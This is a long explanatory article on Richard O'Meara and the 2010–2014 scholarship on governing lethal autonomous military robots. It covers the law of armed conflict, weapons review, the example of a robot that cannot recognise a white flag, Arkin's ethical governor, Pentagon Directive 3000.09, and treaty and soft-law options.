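# Richard O'Meara on the governance of military robots

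## Who is Richard O'Meara, and what did he ask about military robots?

Richard M. O'Meara is a retired U.S. Army brigadier general, a lawyer and a university lecturer in international affairs. Between 2010 and 2014 he wrote and spoke about how societies govern new military technology, particularly robots. He asked whether existing laws, treaties, professional codes and institutions could keep control of machines that fight, or whether new ones would be needed.

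O'Meara came to the subject as a soldier and military lawyer. According to his résumé, he enlisted in the infantry in 1967 and served as an infantry officer in South Vietnam in 1969–70. His decorations include the Silver Star and two Purple Hearts. He earned a law degree from Fordham University in 1975 and spent the rest of his military career in the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's legal branch, much of it as a reservist who also ran a litigation firm. In 1990 he advised American forces in Panama and the new Panamanian government on international law. From 1996 to 2000 he was a brigadier general and assistant to the Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior lawyer, whom he advised on a reserve force of 3,000 lawyers and paralegals. Some accounts put his retirement from the Army in 2002, but his résumé lists legal service through 2005, into the Iraq war.

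He also taught the law of war abroad from 1996 for the Defense Institute for International Legal Studies, an American military school, to soldiers and civilians in countries that included Cambodia, Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Iraq. In 2004 he worked on a friend-of-the-court brief in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the case over whether the Geneva Conventions protected detainees at Guantánamo Bay. Military robots also raise the question of whether an old body of rules still applies in a situation its drafters did not foresee. He began teaching at Rutgers University in 2005, held a resident fellowship at the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership in 2009–10, and received his doctorate from Rutgers in 2011. His work on robots dates from the fellowship year.

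### A consortium and four works

The Stockdale Center and two other university ethics centres, at Arizona State and Case Western Reserve, were behind the Consortium for Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security (CETMONS). Its chair was Brad Allenby, who teaches engineering and ethics at Arizona State. "There is no place in government that is focused on these issues," Allenby said in the university's announcement, *Organization analyzes how new war weapons will impact society* (2009). He complained that the armed forces study what a new weapon does in battle but pay less attention to what happens when the technology returns to civilian life. The members divided into ten "thrust groups", including one on the law, ethics and governance of robotics.

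Most of these people had ties to the defence world. Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Group Joins Military Technology Consortium* (2011) names researchers from Rutgers, Georgia Tech and several military academies and colleges, along with senior staff from the Pentagon, the arms maker General Dynamics and the Navy office that runs its strategic weapons programmes. Such a group was more likely to ask how to govern armed robots than whether anyone should have them. Allenby worried about lost privacy if the technology were used at home, but also about a public backlash that might deprive the military of something it needed.

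The consortium's first year of research ended at the McCain Conference in Annapolis on 22 and 23 April 2010, according to ASU News' *Garreau to attend McCain Conference at Naval Academy* (2010). The Stockdale Center had devoted that year's fellowships to the ethics of emerging military technologies, and the conference covered four of them, which Congressional Digest's *Ethical Ramifications of New Military Technologies* (2013) lists as unmanned systems, soldier enhancements, non-lethal weapons and cyber-warfare. O'Meara's talk was titled "Contemporary Governance Architecture Regarding Emerging Military Robotics Technology". In *Executive Summary and Command Brief*, Barrett (2010) published the conference summary that the center prepared for the Chief of Naval Operations and the Commandant of the Marine Corps.

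The group's longest treatment of robots, Marchant, Allenby and colleagues' *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, followed in 2011 in a Columbia University law journal. Its eleven authors were all members of the robotics thrust group. O'Meara is listed tenth, but the names are alphabetical after that of the lead author, the Arizona State law professor Gary Marchant. The article does not say who wrote what, except that its technical background comes from a 2009 book by one of them, the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin.

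Two details suggest that O'Meara helped write the fourth part, on existing rules. It uses the phrase "contemporary governance architecture", which he had put in the title of his talk a year earlier. It also cites the 1962 Drug Amendments, an unexpected statute in an article on robots and one on which he had published in 1980. These details don't prove that he helped write it, and the arguments in that part belong to all eleven authors.

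O'Meara's own chapter, "Contemporary Governance Architecture Regarding Robotics Technologies: An Assessment", appeared in *Robot Ethics*, a collection edited by Lin, Abney and Bekey (2012). Patrick Lin was another of the article's eleven authors and had also been an ethics fellow at the Naval Academy. O'Meara's résumé dates the chapter to 2011, probably because the book came out before its official year; Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2011) posted the table of contents that December.

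The editors put the chapter in the book's part on law, alongside Peter Asaro on the legal responsibility of robots and Ryan Calo on privacy, rather than in the part on military robots, which has chapters by Noel Sharkey and others. The chapter's title also omits the word "military", which was in the title of the talk. The placement and the title suggest a wider frame, in which armed robots are one case of a general difficulty that law has with robotics. The last of the four works, *Governing Military Technologies in the 21st Century* (Palgrave Macmillan, 2014), widens the subject differently, by including military technologies other than robots.

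### Military robots around 2010

Most of the military robots that Marchant and colleagues describe used lethal force only with a person at the controls. The best known were remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator, which carried Hellfire missiles and struck targets in Afghanistan and Pakistan. An operator watched through the aircraft's cameras and decided when to fire.

SWORDS was a ground robot, an armed version of the small tracked TALON, that could carry a machine gun or a .50 calibre rifle. By April 2008, three of them had spent more than a year in the field, according to a manufacturer's figure cited in the article. A successor called MAARS, which could carry a grenade launcher, was ready to replace them. Lisa Shay, a serving Army lieutenant colonel, wrote *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a Naval War College paper on lethally armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan.

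Other weapons, some of them old, already did more by themselves. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships at close range, can search for a target, track it, fire and check whether the target was destroyed, all without a human command at each step. The Navy's CAPTOR mine launches a torpedo when it detects a submarine. The article also lists Patriot anti-aircraft batteries, "fire and forget" missiles and even ordinary land mines, since all of them sense something and respond to it with force. Such weapons could also malfunction, as a semi-autonomous anti-aircraft gun did in South Africa in 2007, killing nine soldiers.

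The article's main subject is a further step, the lethal autonomous robot (LAR), which it defines as a robotic weapon that can exert lethal force without human control or intervention. The usual term today is "autonomous weapon system". The article places LARs on the "not-too-distant" horizon, yet a Phalanx gun in automatic mode already seems to fit the definition. The article's answer is that a human remains in charge of systems like Phalanx and responsible for their use of force, though without supervising each shot. This distinction depends on the people around the weapon and can't be found by inspecting the hardware.

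The Aegis fire-control system on Navy ships shows the difficulty, because whether it meets the definition of a LAR depends on which of its four settings is in use. In "semiautomatic", a human decides whether to fire. In "automatic special", humans set the priorities and the computer works out how to carry them out. In "automatic", people can still follow events, but the system runs without their input. In "casualty", the system takes whatever action it calculates is needed to save the ship.

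The authors recognize the problem and explore some of its implications. A robot that carries a gun today may carry cargo tomorrow, and autonomy may mean only that it finds its own route to a destination. They even call a LAR "more of a cultural construct than a technology" and say that the intention behind its use matters most. If they are right, a rule written for a particular kind of machine will fail to achieve its purpose, and the software and sensors that make up a LAR will keep improving for civilian reasons regardless of the rule.

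### Why armies wanted more autonomy

The article gives several reasons to expect that humans would give up more control over military robots. Radio links fail, and enemies jam them. A remotely controlled robot that loses its link is useless, or worse, so an army that depends on robots will want them to keep operating as a soldier would when cut off from headquarters.

Speed is another reason. As machines react faster, waiting for a person to approve each action becomes a greater disadvantage. The article quotes the military writer Thomas Adams, who had warned a decade earlier of weapons "too fast, too small, too numerous" for humans to direct.

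Robots can also reduce casualties. A robot can go first into a building or up to a roadside bomb, and one soldier with several robots can do work that used to take many. According to the article, American voters expect their armed forces to be able to act anywhere in the world but have become much less willing to accept deaths among their own troops, while an ageing population supplies fewer recruits. The article describes the military's resulting aim as a kind of productivity, measured in missions accomplished per soldier lost. Congress had been pushing for unmanned systems since 2001, when, by the article's account, it set a target that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground vehicles by 2015.

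These reasons support two different conclusions. Saving soldiers' lives is a reason to use unmanned weapons, and remote control already achieves most of it, since the pilot of a Predator can sit near Las Vegas while the aircraft is over Iraq. The reasons for taking the human out of the decision to fire are the failing radio link, the need for speed and, once there are more robots than people to steer them, the shortage of soldiers. Someone could accept the whole case for drones and still reject LARs. The article does not separate the two when it states that the trend is clear and that armies will ultimately deploy autonomous robots in war.

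Arkin's material adds a more hopeful reason: robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, and it does not panic or take revenge. The article presents this as an expectation about future machines, "despite the current state of the art", not as a demonstrated result.

### What would count as governing them

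The laws in question are chiefly the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which limits how states and armed groups may fight, whether or not the war itself is justified. The article draws five principles from it. Weapons must not cause unnecessary suffering. Military necessity permits only the force needed to make the enemy submit quickly, and only where no other rule forbids it. Discrimination, or distinction, requires attackers to aim at military targets, not civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to act against foreseeable crimes by their subordinates.

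Governance architecture includes these laws, along with treaties on particular weapons, national policy, military doctrine, the ethical codes of engineers and other professions, and the campaign groups and journalists who watch what governments develop. Many of these were created for purposes unrelated to robots. In both his 2010 talk and the article, O'Meara asks how well the whole collection governs robots.

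Answering the question requires a standard, and Marchant and colleagues propose four features of a governance system that people comply with. They give no examples with the list, but other parts of the article contain some.

- Expectations are clear. The Hague Convention of 1907 on sea mines forbids a navy to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving its control, and a captain can tell whether a given mine complies.
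- Norms are feasible under existing political, cultural and legal conditions. In the 1990s the Red Cross proposed medical criteria for banning weapons, for instance if more than a quarter of the people they wounded died in the field, and governments rejected them because they took no account of military necessity.
- All stakeholders have some part in making the rules. For robots that would include civilian programmers, who might face legal liability if their code failed to recognise a white flag.
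- Results can be measured, and the rules revised in response. If armies had to log every engagement by an armed robot, reviewers could count the mistakes and tighten the rule when the count rose.

The Red Cross proposal did well on two of the marks. Its thresholds were unusually clear, and anyone with hospital records could have measured compliance. It failed because it did poorly on feasibility alone. So the marks can conflict, because the more precise a rule about robots is, the more easily a government can see what it would have to give up.

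The list is weak as a theory of governance. The authors call the four marks best practice and cite general writing on good governance, mostly from the field of development, but they don't show that rules with these features lead to more compliance than rules without them. The eight-item United Nations list they mention in a footnote includes accountability and transparency, but the four marks include neither by name. This omission matters because states often develop weapons in secret.

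The authors also want governance to ensure that developers consider an invention's long-term effects and that its future users know about them before anyone deploys it, ideally while it is still being designed. But they don't want legislation to be so heavy that it discourages innovation, which leaves much room for disagreement about how much law is too much. In 2011, they judged the existing architecture against their four criteria and found it "wholly inadequate to the task".

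## Did existing law already govern military robots well enough?

Despite that verdict, some existing law did apply to military robots. Marchant and colleagues found no law or treaty that dealt specifically with them, but found a patchwork of general rules on the use of force, treaties on particular weapons and the law of armed conflict, which together covered robots "piecemeal (if at all)". They thought governments could build on this patchwork. They state the verdict before surveying the evidence and never score each part of the patchwork against their four marks of successful governance, but the survey is detailed enough for a reader to try.

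Professional codes lack clarity. Most deal with duties to clients and competitors, and few contain concrete duties to society about new technology. The American Psychological Association tells its members to do no harm, but only as an unenforceable aspiration. The 1998 commencement programme for Berkeley's engineering graduates included a clearer pledge never to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings". Taken literally, the pledge would end all work on weapons, so it isn't feasible. South Korea had not settled the terms of its proposed code of ethics for robots, which mainly concerned human control over robots and people's addiction to them.

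Watchdog groups bring outsiders into the discussion and help journalists report on a technology, but they can't make rules or publicise classified programmes they don't know about. The article describes American technology policy as relying on competition to produce inventions and on government to deal with the worst results. Lawmakers can learn from those results, but only after people have been hurt. Congress passed the 1962 Drug Amendments, one of the article's examples, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad.

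### The five principles applied to robots

The law of armed conflict matters more than any of these, and according to Marchant and colleagues, the United States "acknowledges and generally honors" the law's five principles. The principles differ greatly in how much they constrain a robot.

The ban on superfluous injury concerns a weapon's design, since some weapons are inhumane however a soldier uses them. The Red Cross's medical test of 1996, which governments, the American one in particular, rejected for ignoring military necessity, was meant to identify such weapons. Under these SIrUS criteria (for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering"), a weapon would fail if it caused any of the following:

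- a specific disease, abnormal physiological state, permanent disability or disfigurement;
- field mortality above 25%, or hospital mortality above 5%;
- grade 3 wounds, the most severe on the Red Cross scale;
- effects for which doctors have no well-recognised and proven treatment.

Even if governments had adopted the test, it would hardly have affected robots. A machine gun causes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer fires it, but the worry about LARs is whom they will shoot.

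To apply the principle of military necessity, a commander has to know what would count as victory and how to tell that the enemy has submitted. Both are far harder to judge against insurgents than against an army. The principle is also based on the assumption that long wars cause more suffering than short ones, so it could support using a robot that ended the fighting sooner.

Proportionality depends on the particular attack. The same robot, firing the same weapon, might act lawfully against a headquarters in the desert and unlawfully against a single sniper in a crowded apartment block. Laboratory tests therefore cannot settle the question in advance, and a person or a machine has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage at the time of the attack.

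The principle of discrimination forbids attacks on civilians, and also weapons that can't be aimed at a military objective or whose effects can't be limited. Whether a robot meets this standard also depends on the setting. A robot in a village must be able to tell a soldier from a farmer, but a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles rarely has to. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, point out that the highly automated weapons already in service mostly defend against other machines in places with few civilians.

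Command responsibility assumes that soldiers act and superiors decide when and how. It covers only foreseeable crimes, which is a problem because a robot's actions can be hard to foresee. Marchant and colleagues describe programs with millions of lines of code, written by teams in which nobody knows the whole program. Robots that learn are even harder to predict; if designers could predict what a robot would need to do, they could simply program it to do that. A general might therefore say truthfully that nobody could have foreseen what the robot did. A court might answer that sending an unpredictable weapon into a town was itself the offence, but the article does not explore this reply.

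The article concludes that the principles would restrict lethal autonomous robots to some extent but probably not enough, because the principles are ambiguous and it is uncertain how binding they are. The second reason is weak, since discrimination and proportionality bind all states as customary law, whatever treaties they have joined. Ambiguity is a better reason, particularly for proportionality, because two competent officers can disagree about it given the same facts.

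### Checking weapons before use and prosecuting people afterwards

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of each new weapon in some or all circumstances. The main text of O'Meara's article misdates the protocol to 1997, though a footnote gives the correct year, 1977. The article also wrongly says that the United States is not a signatory. The United States signed in December 1977 but never ratified the protocol, so the article is still right that the treaty's review requirement does not bind it.

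The United States reviews its weapons anyway. Its lawyers ask three questions, according to Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy*, a chapter in the same collection as O'Meara's: whether the weapon causes needless or disproportionate suffering, whether soldiers can control it well enough to direct it at a lawful target, and whether a treaty or domestic law prohibits it. The second question, about control, seems well suited to robots.

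It can be difficult to decide what counts as a new weapon. The Predator first passed review as a surveillance aircraft. When the military armed it with Hellfire missiles, Sharkey reports, its lawyers decided that the combination needed no review because each part had already passed. Soldiers can also make a weapon without seeking approval. One American unit in Iraq loaded Claymore mines onto the MARCbot, a robot that resembles a toy truck and was meant for looking under cars, and sent it after insurgents hiding in alleys.

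Software widens this gap because lawyers who review only the drone may miss the software that chooses the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

Prosecution is the other check. Under universal jurisdiction, a state may try certain grave crimes wherever they happened and whatever the nationality of those involved. Marchant and colleagues mention Belgium, Germany and Spain as countries that had entertained such cases, mostly over genocide, torture and illegal interrogation. They suggest that decisions to develop or field an illegal weapon could also be prosecuted this way, but cite no example. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the weapon was illegal, which depends on the same ambiguous principles.

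### A robot that cannot recognise a white flag

One of the article's examples shows how the rules might work in practice. Soldiers throw a small armed robot, three feet long or less, through a window, and it starts shooting "like a whirling dervish". Someone inside raises a white flag, but the robot's software can't recognise it, and the robot kills him.

People have surrendered to machines. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved improvised white flags at an unarmed Pioneer drone that was surveying damage from the battleship *Wisconsin*'s guns. The surrender worked because people were watching through the drone's camera.

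The thrown robot's shot violates the 1907 Hague regulations on land warfare, which forbid killing an enemy who has laid down his arms and surrendered. Of the article's five principles, discrimination fits the case best, if it protects surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Necessity also counts against the shot, since the man has already submitted. Proportionality has little bearing, because it concerns incidental harm to civilians, and the bullets are ordinary ones.

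Soldiers may lawfully throw a hand grenade into a defended room, even though it can't recognise a white flag either. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, an article on why recognising surrender is hard for robots, Sparrow (2015) argues that a weapon's inability to notice surrender need not make its use unethical if there is little time to surrender between launch and impact. For weapons that operate with great autonomy or for a long time after release, he expects the controversy to continue until they can recognise surrender reliably. The thrown robot resembles a grenade for its first second or two, but after a minute it is more like a soldier who refuses to take prisoners, because people in the room have had time to surrender.

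Marchant and colleagues focus on the civilian programmer, and suggest that liability might "reach back" to that person years later. They raise the same possibility in a case where a robot sentry shoots a bartender who points a finger like a gun to cure a customer's hiccups. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a programmer who overlooked something has neither. A commander is more exposed to liability. An officer who knows that the robot can't see white flags, and sends it into a room where people may want to surrender, knowingly risks killing them as they do so. If the developers hid the defect from the officer, more of the blame falls on them.

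Under the Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, whether or not a court can find a guilty individual. The dead man's family might therefore be able to blame a government even if no individual could be tried for his death.

Another convention of 1907, on sea mines, dealt with unattended weapons more directly. Besides setting the one-hour limit for drifting mines, it forbids anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose, and torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing. The drafters accepted that a mine couldn't tell a warship from a ferry, and instead of requiring it to, they limited how long it could stay dangerous. The thrown robot could have a similar limit, such as a timer that disables its gun after ten seconds. Marchant and colleagues use the convention more narrowly, to argue that someone would remain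 legally responsible for a robot submarine that had lost its mother ship.

### Could a robot obey the law better than a soldier?

Another remedy is to build the law into the robot. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe an "ethical governor", developed with Army funding and named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor is software that sits between the program that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. If the program proposes a lethal response outside the set of ethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with no action or an acceptable alternative.

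The governor permits a shot only if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, no law of war or rule of engagement prohibits firing (near a cultural landmark, for example), and at least one rule of engagement requires force. It then searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. If none is proportionate, the robot does not fire. When a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a noncombatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner.

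The governor would save the man with the white flag if the robot had already recognised the flag, but recognising it is not the governor's job. Arkin and colleagues assume that targets are identified accurately, and acknowledge that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Their prototype, built in a simulator, can apply rules to the facts it receives, but it does not do the harder task of getting those facts right on a battlefield.

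Sharkey thought that robots could not tell civilians from combatants. A computer needs a precise definition of a civilian, and the 1977 protocol defines one only as a person who is not a combatant. Cameras and heat sensors might show that something is human, but not what that person intends. Hard cases include children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

Part of this argument is out of date. Modern image-recognition systems learn categories from examples, so the lack of a written definition is no longer a barrier in principle. Intention is still hard to judge, because a burial party and an ambush can look alike from above. Learning also brings back the unpredictability that makes command responsibility hard to apply.

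Proportionality depends less on perception. Sharkey argues that no metric exists for weighing an insurgent's death against a child's, and that the calculation must also include the chance that the target isn't there at all. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Marchant and colleagues quote, similarly doubted that machines would make such context-dependent judgements reliably "for the foreseeable future". Human commanders have no metric either, but they make the judgement and others can question them about it afterwards.

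Arkin's case is comparative, however, so a list of robots' errors does not refute it. It rests partly on an Army survey that found disturbing ethical attitudes among American soldiers and marines in Iraq. Sharkey himself recounts how the human operators of a Predator mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and killed three people, who were reportedly collecting scrap metal. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers rather than with perfect compliance. Such a comparison needs error rates for both under similar conditions, which Arkin's simulations could not provide.

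Better performance would not answer Sparrow's other objection, about responsibility. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and found serious problems with blaming any of them for a robot's war crime. Marchant and colleagues do not take a side. The objection is strongest when nobody could have predicted the robot's behaviour, and much weaker for the thrown robot, whose defect the commander could have known about.

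Recent writers remain divided. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they can't tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, including soldiers trying to surrender. It presents the weapons as a step towards less brutal wars despite "their very real limitations". According to Hamilton and Wood's *Book Review*, Paddy Walker argues in the 2025 book *War Without Oversight* that unsupervised weapons are neither practical nor feasible, because they would need to understand the meaning of what they sense.

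Hamilton and Wood object that militaries are mostly automating narrower functions, with people still involved. In Ukraine, for example, autonomy helps drones keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. A system that steers a drone for the last part of its flight, towards a target a person chose, raises few of the problems Sharkey describes.

### Is the law insufficient, or only hard to apply?

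Anderson and Waxman argue that the law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons, as it does every other weapon. Special treaties are the exception, they say, and weapons review already provides a "robust legal process". They add that automation can help an attacker comply with the law by shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it, which leaves less time for civilians to wander into the area.

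This contradicts Marchant and colleagues less than it seems to, because they agreed that the principles applied but doubted that general principles would be enough by themselves. The Predator and the MARCbot support that doubt, since a review can't restrain a weapon that never goes through it. But neither example proves that governments need new substantive rules, because stricter reviews might be enough. Hamilton and Wood similarly criticize Walker for calling for a legal requirement of human control without doctrinal analysis showing that existing principles fall short.

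In 2021 the Red Cross recommended that states adopt new rules banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and those designed or used to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. These rules would ban the robot thrown through the window even if it could recognise a white flag. The limit on duration applies the idea behind the 1907 mine rule to a much wider class of weapons.

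The United States chose internal policy instead. In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In January 2023 the department replaced the original text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

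The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, Breaking Defense reported, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for approving weapons and a working group to oversee the process. The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense and other reporters. But it requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to Garamone (2023) in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. In the white-flag case, these duties would make it harder for the commander to blame the robot.

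The directive meets some of the 2011 criteria. It is feasible, because the department wrote it for itself, and officials can revise it, though this also lets them loosen it. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed rewrite might cut testing or curtail human judgement. He credited the 2023 version with requiring weapons to work as intended, stay within a set area and allow termination. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

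The Pentagon is preparing to use many more unmanned weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for these weapons to begin initial operations by October 2027.

The directive is weakest on clarity, because it leaves "appropriate" undefined. A US Senate panel has approved a bill that would define the term, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, so that investigators of a wrongful killing could find out what the machine had detected and why it fired.

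## Could arms control or non-binding agreements fill the gaps?

National rules of this kind bind only the country that makes them, so Marchant and colleagues also considered treaties and less formal arrangements between governments. They prescribed nothing, but they thought some coordinated international oversight was warranted and expected it to start with the less formal arrangements.

### Six things a treaty can restrict

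A treaty can limit a weapon without banning it. O'Meara and his coauthors sorted existing arms control agreements by what they restrict, and offered these categories as options for anyone drafting rules on lethal autonomous robots.

| What the treaty restricts | A precedent |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) forbids states to acquire, produce or keep germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. |
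| Research and development | The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) forbids states to develop chemical munitions. Few treaties, if any, forbid all the research that might help to make a weapon. |
| Testing | The Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground if no radioactive debris crosses a border. |
| Deployment | A 2002 treaty required the United States and Russia to cut their deployed strategic nuclear warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by the end of 2012. |
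| Transfer | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) forbids the nuclear powers that join it to hand the weapons to anyone else. |
| Use | A 1995 protocol forbids the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It also outlaws trade in them, but not development or stockpiling. |

Drafters can combine these measures. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 covers almost all of them, from developing anti-personnel mines to transferring them. By contrast, a 1999 convention among American states only requires its members to report the heavy weapons they import, export or bring into service.

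The authors note that someone could write a similar list of ways to monitor and enforce a treaty, but they don't write one themselves. For robots, it would be the harder of the two lists to write.

### A gun on a bomb-disposal robot

Marchant and colleagues warn that limits based on a technology's quantity or intended use are exceptionally difficult to verify without highly intrusive inspections. They are discussing germs, which a laboratory may grow for a vaccine or a weapon. The warning applies at least as well to SWORDS, because soldiers use the same TALON robot, without the gun, for bomb disposal.

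A treaty that forbade armies to acquire robots designed to kill without human control would be hard to verify. Suppose an inspector found fifty TALONs in one building of a depot and a rack of machine guns in the next. The army could lawfully own both. Even guns already mounted on the robots would not prove a violation, because a soldier fires the gun on SWORDS, the armed version of the TALON, by remote control, and the treaty would allow that. The robots would break the treaty only if they had software that let them fire without human control, and a technician could install it after the inspector left.

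Most of the arms control options are hard to verify. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but a ban on testing targeting software would be harder to check because developers can run the tests in a simulator. Inspectors enforcing a cap on deployment could count tracked vehicles but could not tell which were autonomous. A ban on use is easier to verify because an attack leaves witnesses and wreckage, but often only the attacker's own logs would show whether a person had ordered the shot.

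Inspectors could verify compliance with a treaty only if it restricted something they can see, such as whether a ground robot carries a gun. But a ban on armed ground robots would also outlaw remotely controlled ones, which armies already have and want to keep. Drafters therefore have to choose between a rule that is easy to verify but covers too much and a rule aimed at autonomy that depends largely on trust.

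The authors also describe general limits of arms control. Treaties bind states and reach armed groups only indirectly, for instance by requiring each government to prohibit the weapon on its own territory. Yet the authors thought terrorist groups might pose a significant threat of using LARs. States can also refuse to join a treaty, or leave it. The UN Security Council can instead bind every UN member by resolution, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto one.

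### An old treaty and a new campaign

Governments could write a new treaty or add to an existing one. For the second option, the authors thought the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which more than 100 states had ratified, was worth exploring. Its operative rules are in five separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Governments could add a sixth protocol to cover robots.

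Marchant and colleagues thought the best argument for including robots in the CCW was the principle cited in its preamble against superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. This seems the wrong choice, since that principle hardly constrains robots. The convention's full title also mentions weapons with "indiscriminate effects", which is much closer to what critics of LARs fear.

In September 2009 four critics, Noel Sharkey, Robert Sparrow, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They wanted an agreement modelled on those for nuclear and biological weapons, and called for a ban on military robots in space and on robots that carry nuclear weapons. A year later, a majority of the participants at an ICRAC workshop in Berlin went further and called for a prohibition on the further development, acquisition,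 deployment and use of autonomous robot weapons.

ICRAC's founding document had only proposed discussing whether machines should be allowed to decide to kill. The Berlin statement called it unacceptable for machines to make that decision and required that at least one person be responsible for every decision to kill. Mark Gubrud, who presented the first version of the statement, later described this in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (2012) as a new principle that its supporters did not claim to derive from existing law.

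Gubrud, writing for himself and not for ICRAC, did not think the usual legal arguments could support a complete ban. People also misidentify targets, especially under fire, and a robot that can recognise someone carrying a weapon might kill fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on a roof. If accuracy were the only problem, he wrote, the answer would be to regulate the weapons and go slowly until they improved.

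He argued for a ban because war has so far consisted of deliberate human acts. People who kill feel the burden of it, and people who suffer losses can decide to stop fighting. Machines that fought according to military doctrine would have no such reason to stop. He accepted an exception for guns like Phalanx when they protect people from incoming weapons, provided humans supervise them and keep them off until there is a warning of attack.

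Better sensors would not weaken this argument, though they would weaken one based on robots' mistakes. But governments would have to accept a new principle, whereas an argument based on existing law would only require them to apply rules they already recognise. This argument is also more persuasive about a future in which machines routinely decide whom to kill than about a single missile that picks out a tank by itself.

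Marchant and colleagues were doubtful about the campaign, since ICRAC was small and did not seem to have the momentum to bring about a new legal regime. They asked whether restrictions on LARs made sense and were politically and technically feasible, and whether ICRAC's specific proposal was a good one, but did not answer. They acknowledged that outsiders had succeeded before, when the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups, led the effort that produced the 1997 treaty.

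Later events have weakened the doubt about momentum much more than the doubt about political feasibility. By the start of 2024, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for new law on autonomous weapons, had more than 250 member organisations in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), one of its founders.

### Four softer options

"Soft law" means norms that guide conduct without being legally enforceable. Marchant and colleagues preferred to start with soft law because formal treaties are slow and expensive to negotiate, hard to enforce, and slow to adapt when technology changes. Soft law also gives people outside government a larger role in writing the rules. This part of the article draws on Marchant's earlier work on nanotechnology, so it is weak evidence of O'Meara's own views on arms control.

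The first option is a code of conduct. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the safety of early genetic engineering, and their guidelines were widely followed. Codes are quick to write and easy to revise, and the authors thought that the discussion involved in writing one might do more good than the finished text. But anyone can write a code. In synthetic biology three groups, including the US government, had proposed competing codes, and nothing settled which took precedence.

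Asilomar is also a less encouraging precedent than it looks. The National Institutes of Health made following the guidelines a condition of its funding. The equivalent funder for military robots is a defence ministry, which also buys the weapons.

Regular dialogue between officials of different countries can lead to coordinated national rules. In the Australia Group, officials from 41 countries meet every year and agree on a list of materials useful for chemical and biological weapons. Each country then controls exports of those materials through its own licences, although the arrangement is not legally binding. It depends on good faith, which is easier to maintain when members mainly want to keep weapons away from others than when they are restraining themselves, as they would be with LARs.

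Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to reduce mistrust. The authors suggest a limited moratorium on deploying LARs, an international conference, or an exchange of technical information, including on how to verify a future treaty. States would give up little by holding a conference. A moratorium would be as hard to check as a treaty, and an army that explained how its robots choose targets would help its enemies fool the robots.

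The last option, a framework convention, is partly hard law. States first sign an agreement with few obligations, which sets up regular meetings and perhaps a small secretariat, and they add stricter protocols later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was weak at first, but the Montreal Protocol and its amendments strengthened it. The first agreement is deliberately weak to attract governments that would refuse anything stronger, but the risk is that states may never add the stricter protocols.

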